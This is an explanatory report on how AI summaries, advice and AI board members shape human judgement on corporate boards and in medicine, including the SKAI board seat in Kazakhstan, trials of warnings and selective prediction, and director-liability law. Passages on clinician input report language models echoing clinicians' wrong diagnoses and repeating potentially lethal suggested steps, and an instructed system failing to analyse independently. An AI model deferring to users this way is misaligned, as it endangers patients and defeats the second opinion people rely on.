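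A summary can shape a decision without recommending anything. Suppose the papers for an acquisition run to 400 pages. A two-page AI summary opens with the target's sales growth and leaves out a dispute over its most valuable patent. The directors ask sensible questions about growth, weigh the answers and approve the deal. They have used their judgement, but only on the facts in the summary.

This kind of influence is hard to detect because a director who starts with the AI summary has no earlier view to compare with her final one. In experiments on advice, by contrast, participants answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards.

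Directors relied on other people's summaries long before AI. In *The rise of AI board members*, an article for the International Bar Association, Bana and Julka (2026) point out that boards get most of their information from the executives they are meant to supervise. A director who runs her own AI tool on the full papers might find a patent dispute that management had played down. Some directors barely read their papers, so for them the alternative to an AI summary might be reading almost nothing.

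AI could equally strengthen management's influence. Comments in Deloitte's survey suggest that in some companies the staff who prepare board papers are the ones using AI. A director's AI tool may then summarise a text that another AI system has already shortened, and it cannot restore what the first system left out.

AI-suggested questions seem less likely to displace judgement, because someone still has to answer them. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers board meetings, told Birchall about a director who has started asking questions they would never have asked. In Corporate Board Member's survey, 37% of directors on risk committees used AI to draft or refine questions for management, compared with 20% of other directors. But a good question is only useful if the director can judge the answer. A director who reads out a question about currency hedging and cannot follow the finance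 chief's reply makes the meeting look more rigorous than it is.

### When every director reads the same summary

Suppose eight directors each read parts of a long set of papers, and each has a 20% chance of spotting a dangerous clause in a loan agreement. If whether one director spots it is independent of whether the others do, the probability that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

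Now suppose they all read the same AI summary instead, and it has a 60% chance of mentioning the clause. Each director is three times as likely to know about the clause, but the chance that anyone on the board knows falls from 83% to 60%. Directors could therefore truthfully report that AI had made them better informed even though the board had become worse at catching this problem.

The example exaggerates the danger in some ways. Directors' mistakes are not fully independent without AI either, since directors often read the same executive summary first. Two directors can also get different summaries from the same tool if they ask it different questions. And when a summary does mention the clause, all eight directors know about it, so nobody has to persuade seven colleagues who missed it.

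A second tool would help if it made different mistakes. If half the directors read a summary from another system that was just as good but failed independently, the probability that at least one director would learn of the clause would rise to 84% (1 − 0.4²). In practice, many directors use the same or related tools. In OnBoard's survey, 58% had used ChatGPT and 53% had used Microsoft Copilot, which has relied heavily on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

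Security concerns push companies towards a single tool. An article from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, NTU (2026), presents the case for giving every director the same secure system, so that all have equally good support and do not paste confidential papers into public chatbots. A shared system would solve that security problem but would also make shared errors more likely unless some directors kept reading the original papers.

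None of these surveys measured how AI summaries affect boards' decisions or whether directors who share a tool make the same mistakes. They asked what directors use AI for, so the answers don't show what directors overlooked. Researchers could test both effects by giving several boards the same papers with a serious problem in them. Some boards would read only the papers, some would share one AI summary, and some would get a different AI summary for each director. The researchers would count how many boards in each group raised the problem.

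### Arguing against a proposal and breaking a deadlock

An AI system that argues against a proposal can influence the board's judgement more directly than a summary does, because it gives reasons to decide one way. It may still improve that judgement. Bana and Julka describe a study in which the Austrian company Giesswein brought AI into its executives' meetings. The AI mainly helped by interrupting the executives' usual thinking and slowing them down enough to reflect, although this depended on people being willing to question its output.

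Some executives have built digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions, according to Brian Stafford, chief executive of Diligent. A chief executive who has practised against a replica of her most sceptical director will probably have better answers for him. The practice might lead her to fix a weak plan, or it might only help her persuade him to approve it.

AI may also let chief executives avoid the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a chief executive who can consult an AI agent when deciding whether to deal with a problem alone or ask the board for help. If the AI makes her confident enough to act alone, the directors lose the chance to judge the problem. But it might instead show her that the problem is serious enough to need them.

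Using AI to break a deadlock comes closer to displacement. Suppose a board splits four to four on closing a factory, and the chair asks an AI system which side has the better case. If a director changes her vote because the answer includes a cost she had forgotten, she has still made the decision. If the board has agreed in advance to follow the answer, the AI's output settles a question that the directors' judgement could not. McEnteggart says some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock, which is usually the chair's job, but she does not name them or describe how they did it.

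### An observer in Abu Dhabi

In early 2024 International Holding Company, a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting observer on its board. The technology company G42 developed the system. The lawyer Yersain Ospanov writes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) that it follows discussions as they happen, identifies the main themes, and can supply data or propose solutions.

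Withholding the vote keeps the legal position simple, because the people on the board still make every decision, but it does not necessarily limit the AI's influence. An observer that comments throughout a meeting could sway every director, which would give it more influence than a single vote. Public descriptions of Aiden Insight explain what it can do, but not how often directors follow its proposals.

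Some claims about AI board members have also been exaggerated. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital fund in Hong Kong, said it had appointed an algorithm to its board and given it a vote on investments. Bana and Julka write that the system had actual voting rights and helped save the fund from collapse. But INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes it as "really just a faster data analyst" and says that human directors weighed its recommendations.

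### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds about $96 billion in state assets. Its only shareholder, the government, elected an AI system called SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025, and the fund presented it to the country's president on 2 October. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). The fund called it an independent member with voting rights. Khodjayev (2025) reported in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* that SKAI would join its first meeting "under a testing regime", so the appointment was partly a trial from the start.

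At that meeting, later in October, the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. According to the official account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), SKAI reported that the fund had bought 721 billion tenge of goods from domestic producers, 75% more than a year earlier. Other board members asked about the efficiency of projects, but the account mentions no question or objection from SKAI. The fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items", according to Birchall.

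In January 2026, Samruk-Kazyna's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI, the AI member of the fund's board, had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items. He said it had written an opinion on every item and, like the other members, had voted for practically all of them. He did not identify any item on which SKAI had disagreed with the rest of the board. His remarks appear in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a Kazakh news report.

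None of these accounts mentions an outcome that SKAI changed, and its vote alone is unlikely to have changed one. The board decides by simple majority, and the attendance records in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* show that no more than six people voted alongside SKAI in 2025. With all six present, SKAI could have decided a matter only if they had split three to three, which cannot have happened often if the members nearly always agreed.

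SKAI's written opinions could have influenced directors more than its vote did, if directors read them before making up their minds. The agreement between SKAI and the directors doesn't show whether the opinions swayed anyone. Boards approve most of what reaches them, and a system that has learned from 17 years of one board's decisions would probably favour the same kinds of proposals. To find out, the fund could ask directors to record a provisional vote before they see SKAI's opinion.

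It is also unclear how SKAI votes when the board does not meet. In 2025 the fund held 16 of its 21 board meetings in absentia, with members sending in ballots. Ospanov points out that a person has to upload SKAI's papers, set up its participation and perhaps sign its ballot. Kazakh law forbids directors from delegating their work, so a court might treat this help as unlawful delegation. Whoever chooses SKAI's papers and settings may also affect its vote without being a member of the board.

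The larger legal problem is whether SKAI can hold a board seat at all. An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator whether the appointment was lawful. The regulator replied that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns the company, the Russian news agency TASS reported in January 2026. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgement and personal responsibility.

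The fund defended the appointment by citing a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this law determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. He advises investors to seek clauses that provide compensation if a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part.

SKAI nevertheless remained on the board as a pilot, Birchall reported in November 2026, citing a recent filing. Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 report, *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI among the eight members but not among the four independent directors, although the fund had introduced it as independent.

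On 1 December 2026 the fund got a new chief executive, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev demanded reform within the group, criticising excessive bureaucracy and ineffective boards. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that the government has a month to prepare a package of measures. The criticism covers many years and several companies, so it is not a judgement of SKAI.

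Mark Freebairn, the board recruiter quoted earlier, told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but he called this "very uncommon".

### A board of chatbots against boards of people

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared AI and human boards by having six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents discuss the same business case and agenda. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025), published in *Harvard Business Review*, reports the results. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), an article for the UK's Institute of Directors, describes how the researchers judged the boards.

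Each board held a two-hour meeting, which produced a transcript. Independent experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria:

- quality of the decision
- how practical it would be to carry out
- collective learning
- directors' participation
- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. Assessors wrote that the human boards "hesitated and circled around options" and showed "limited engagement with the pre-read". The AI board quoted figures from the papers, resolved discrepancies between them, and set out next steps. It did worse on the informal and personal parts of governance, such as building trust.

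The result is a fair warning to directors who don't read their board papers, but much weaker evidence that an AI board would run a company better. The study tested only one AI board on one business case, so other agents or another problem might have produced a different result. Nobody carried out the decisions, so the assessors could judge only whether they sounded good.

The criteria may also have favoured AI. LLMs are very good at citing documents and writing clear action plans. A transcript shows those strengths clearly but does not capture signals such as a long pause before the finance chief answers a question about cash. AI assessors might prefer the way AI systems write, but that cannot explain the whole result because the human experts reached a similar conclusion.

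The human boards were at a further disadvantage because the executives were discussing a case, not a company they had overseen for years. A real director may remember that the same manager promised the same savings in 2022. That knowledge would matter most when the papers are incomplete or misleading, which an AI board with only those papers would have little chance of noticing.

Like the comparisons of physicians with AI alone, the experiment did not test people and AI together, so it does not show whether directors would defer to an AI on their board. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* recommends using AI boards to rehearse discussions and find blind spots, according to INSEAD's abstract. The abstract also cites a poll in which 94% of 500 chief executives thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. That is a low bar, because a chief executive had to think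 this of only one director to be counted.

### What the law expects of directors

Directors in the UK and in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, may take advice but must make decisions themselves. Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff or outside experts. The protection applies only if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

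This protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, and had not studied the merger documents or asked how he arrived at the price. A board that approved an acquisition after reading only an AI summary could face a similar complaint.

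The Delaware rule is awkward to apply to AI because it covers advice from company staff or "any other person" with the right expertise. If a banker uses AI to prepare a valuation, the directors are still relying on the banker, whom they can question and whose qualifications they can check. If a director asks ChatGPT for the valuation, it is uncertain whether the rule protects her. The Krafton ruling does not settle the question, because the case was decided on the terms of a contract.

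Directors in the UK must exercise independent judgement under section 173 of the Companies Act, and must also use reasonable care, skill and diligence. They can delegate work but must keep supervising it. The courts applied this principle to directors of Barings, a bank that collapsed in 1995 after one of its traders hid enormous losses. By the same reasoning, a board could let an AI system approve small loans, but the directors would have to know enough about its results to notice when it was going wrong.

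Bana and Julka report that some legal scholars would treat AI output much like an outside expert's advice. Directors could use it without being able to explain every step of the system's reasoning, just as they can rely on an engineer's report without being engineers. They would still have to choose and test the system carefully, question its output, and accept responsibility for the decision. An AI system cannot join the board and share that responsibility. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person. The UK requires at least one director to be a natural person and allows companies to fill other seats, but an AI system is neither a person nor a company.

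These rules do not guarantee that directors think for themselves. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on adequate information, and they look for evidence of this in board papers and minutes. A board could discuss an AI analysis, record the discussion carefully and then follow its recommendation out of habit. The minutes would look much the same if the directors had tested every assumption and agreed.

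AI tools that record meetings could give courts more evidence. Pantelides told Stern that a record of every remark might be used against directors in a lawsuit, and that company secretaries have good reason not to write everything down. A fuller record would make it easier to see whether anyone challenged the AI, but a director might not voice her doubts if she knows a shareholder's lawyer may later read them.

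## Which safeguards keep judgement independent?

No tested safeguard reliably stops people from following wrong AI advice. Warnings attached to individual answers worked well in one trial. Deciding before consulting the AI also makes sense, although it may reduce accuracy when the AI is better than the physician. Little or no direct evidence supports regular practice without AI or most of the measures proposed for boards.

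These safeguards mainly address deference. They would do little for a naviHealth coordinator who already disagreed with the software but feared for her job.

### Warnings on individual answers

A warning on a particular answer could help a physician focus her checking on the cases that need it most. She can't tell which answer to doubt from a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

Qazi and colleagues tested such warnings in their second Lahore trial, reported in June 2026. All 72 physicians had trained in using LLMs. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on every one. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

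One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to Qazi and colleagues' trial registration, the light's colour depended on the average of confidence ratings from three LLMs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT were usually right 90% of the time, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and produce a red light.

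Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the first Lahore trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The score covers all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting the three sound recommendations more readily. If the warnings made no difference on those three, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points. Physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

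### When the other models make the same mistake

The traffic light fails if the rating models make the same error. It then shows orange or green for a wrong answer, and the physician may trust that answer more than she would have without the light.

Suppose an AI system gives ten wrong answers, and a physician who sees no warnings rejects six of them. With warnings, six of the ten answers get a red light, and she rejects all six. The other four get a green light because the rating models make the same mistake as the system, and she accepts all four. She still follows four wrong answers, but is now more confident in them.

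The light could probably detect errors more easily in the Lahore trial than it could in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the rating models to make the same ones. Raters are more likely to share the mistakes an AI system makes on its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, where two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. Actual models did so substantially more often, and the more accurate ones had the most similar errors. In Lahore, one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which is from the same family as the model that wrote the advice.

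*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

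Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no safer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small LLM answer each question from a medical exam set eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. A warning based on disagreement would have missed all 100 errors. Larger models would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but physicians mostly need help with questions that are hard even for those models.

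### Hiding answers that are probably wrong

An AI system that can identify its doubtful answers could hide them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For each later patient, an AI system estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw every estimate, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

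| Treatment decisions where the AI's estimate was wrong | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong estimates stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases the AI did mention came to mind more easily.

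The 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before recovered their full accuracy when the system hid its errors, but they were also more likely to be physicians, and the comparison was exploratory. The experiment also gave the safeguard a big advantage, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which estimates to hide. A real system has to predict which of its answers are wrong and will leave some of them visible.

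Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposes showing AI advice only when the clinician is unsure. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026), his team found that AI assistance did not improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists, though it worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. His proposal would also let AI read the cases it is confident about by itself, so it would protect clinicians' judgement in some cases but replace it in others. It would not help patients whose doctors are confident but wrong.

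### Deciding before asking the AI

One safeguard is for physicians to write down their own possible diagnoses before they see the AI's. A physician who reads the AI's suggestion of gallstones before she examines a patient may find the abdomen tender and stop there. If she has already listed a clot in the lung, she can see where the AI's answer differs from hers and needs a reason to rule the clot out. Making her own list first also keeps her in practice.

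*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if physicians answer before or after seeing an AI's analysis. The 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's and criticise both. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 answered first with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise.

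Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The second group had scored 75% with conventional resources before seeing the AI's opinion, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

The three-point advantage for seeing the AI first could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the advantage was 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), so deciding first may well reduce accuracy somewhat. Deciding first did not clearly take longer. Physicians averaged about eleven and a half minutes per case when they decided first and ten and a half when they saw the AI first.

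But the AI in this trial was more accurate than the unaided physicians, so agreeing with it more would usually have raised their scores. Deciding first might have led to better scores with a weaker AI, or with planted errors like those in Lahore. Even with this AI, physicians who answered first improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases after seeing its analysis, but made them worse in 12.

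Deciding first does not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In an earlier radiology experiment that Everett and colleagues cite, participants who had to record a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. Penda Health's clinicians likewise wrote down their plans before the AI commented, and they often ignored sound warnings. Deciding first is therefore most useful where physicians are at least as good as the AI, or where a hospital wants to preserve their skill.

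Patients also seem to prefer that doctors form a view before looking at the AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), participants were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not of those who formed a view first.

### When the doctor sways the AI

An AI's second opinion can be less independent if the AI sees the physician's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians in one group made their own decisions, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently did not.

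The researchers compared 29 of these encounters with 29 in which the AI had not seen a physician's answer. The AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's in 48% of encounters when it had seen them, and all three of a matched physician's in 3% when it had not. A physician who sees her own diagnoses repeated may take this as confirmation, although the AI has partly copied them. The sample was small and covered only two of the six cases, but the difference is very large.

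In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions and settings of eight newer and older models on 61 published cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with a clinician's list of diagnoses. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own list than when working alone. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

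Experts had judged that some of the next steps the misleading clinicians suggested could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Newer models that reason for longer were often harder to sway, but they could still be misled.

The models gained much more from good clinician input than they lost from bad input. When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models were 20 percentage points more likely to include it. Some of this increase came from copying the list, which told the clinician nothing new. Lopez and colleagues found that telling a model the clinician was unsure restored accuracy lost to misleading input while keeping the benefit of good input.

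As a simpler precaution, the physician can write down her view, give the AI only the facts of the case, and then compare its answer with hers. Her choice of facts could still steer the answer, but the AI would not have her diagnosis to copy. Everett and colleagues did not test this order in a separate group.

### Training, explanations and less directive advice

Planted errors misled trained physicians in the first Lahore trial, although training should help physicians recognise when to doubt an AI's answer. In the second trial, trained physicians did better when they were given warnings, which suggests that they still had plenty of room to improve.

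Explanations do not reliably expose bad reasoning. CORA's citations sometimes made wrong answers more convincing, and highlighted X-rays did little to undo the harm from a biased model. Step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' overall accuracy but did not clearly help them reject wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues also separately analysed cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. The step-by-step format had no significant advantage in those cases, although excluding the other cases made an advantage harder to detect.

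In the sepsis experiment, a list of options or a list of treatments to avoid led to no better decisions than a single recommendation, although less directive advice should leave more of the decision to the physician. A list of possible diagnoses also did not protect the radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues.

Training and explanations can still be worthwhile. Doctors need to know that an LLM can invent a reference, and a citation is useful to someone who has time to read it. But a hospital cannot assume that a trained doctor who is given an explanation will catch the AI's mistakes.

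### Regular practice without AI

Many doctors want to protect their skills by working without AI from time to time. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries. Of these, 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI, and 86% considered simulators important for keeping up skills. Formal rules, including a minimum number of real procedures without AI, had the support of 70%. Marchi and Corbetta compare this minimum to aviation rules that make pilots practise flying by hand. The survey shows which safeguards specialists would accept but not whether those safeguards work.

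Ang (2025) reported in *The Straits Times* that two public hospital groups in Singapore, the National University Health System and National Healthcare Group, were introducing "AI-free periods" for doctors. To show whether these help, the hospitals would need to compare doctors who have them with similar doctors who don't, and test both sets of doctors without AI.

No trial described here has made that comparison. The nearest evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), in which trainees learned to stitch a kidney with a surgical robot. Trainees who had AI guidance showing how an expert would move also did better than the others in three sessions without guidance. This suggests that learning with AI need not create dependence, but the unguided sessions were used to measure skill, and the study did not test whether they helped preserve it.

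Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did almost half of their diagnostic examinations without AI. If AI caused the fall in detection there, this frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Perhaps doctors need a longer break from AI to regain the habit of searching for themselves, or need to know how many growths they miss.

Unaided work can also harm patients. In the pooled colonoscopy trials that Zhou cites, AI raised adenoma detection by eight percentage points. At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100 on an AI-free day. Practising on simulators avoids this problem. So would having the doctor examine the patient first and the AI check the recording before the patient leaves, if the equipment allows it.

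AI-free periods could still help measure skill, but a hospital would have to combine many results. If a doctor normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients, chance alone could move her rate by about nine points either way over 100 examinations, which would hide a fall as large as the one in Poland.

### What chief executives and boards can do

Advisers to boards propose similar measures, but have much less evidence for them.

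A chief executive could record her view before consulting AI. If she were considering buying a competitor, she might write that she would pay up to £80 million and would change her mind if the competitor lost its largest customer. If she agrees to pay £110 million after asking ChatGPT, she can check what new fact justified the increase. The evidence for this practice comes from advice experiments with physicians and other participants, not chief executives. Recording a view first protects bad first views as well as good ones. Changhan Kim, for example, wanted to avoid the earnout before he asked ChatGPT for a plan.

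Discussion with peers has more direct support. It improved executives' forecasts in the Nvidia experiment, though they forecast only one share price. In medicine, a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April proposed regular meetings to review patients whose care had involved AI recommendations. Such meetings could reveal errors that individual doctors had missed, as long as the doctors don't all check the cases with the same AI.

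A chief executive who finds that three chatbots agree has learned little more than she would from one, because chatbots tend to make similar errors. Consulting several people is a better check. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by √((1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n). Averaging therefore reduces the error by only 8% for three chatbots with r = 0.77, compared with 32% for three people with r = 0.2.

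A board can also appoint a director or an AI system to argue against a proposal. This should bring out objections that nobody wants to raise, but none of the experiments described here tested an assigned human dissenter on a real board. Wang and colleagues tried something similar on LLMs. When a model had given the same answer eight times, they searched for evidence against that answer and had the model reconsider. It gave up wrong answers 14% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%.

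The challenge thus overturned a much larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. But the 746 unanimous answers included many more right ones, so at those rates it would overturn 21 to 36 right answers and 14 to 27 wrong ones. A board should likewise investigate a strong objection before deciding whether to reverse its decision. The dissenter also needs someone willing to listen. Kim, for example, went ahead despite Maria Park's repeated warnings.

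Finally, boards can reserve some decisions for people. Most of the boards in Board Intelligence's survey said they had discussed which ones, but nobody has shown that such rules change how directors decide. A rule that only the board may approve acquisitions stops AI from making that decision, but directors can follow the rule and still defer to AI by reading its summary and voting yes.

A rule about how people decide could do more. In the earlier example of a dangerous loan clause, the board had a 60% chance of learning about the clause if all eight directors relied on one AI summary. If two of them read the original papers instead, each with a 20% chance of spotting the clause, the board's chance would rise to 74% (1 − 0.4 × 0.8²). With four reading the papers, it would be 84%, about the same as if all eight read them and nobody used the summary. Dividing the reading this way would take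 little extra work, and a company secretary could check that it happened more easily than whether anyone had exercised independent judgement.
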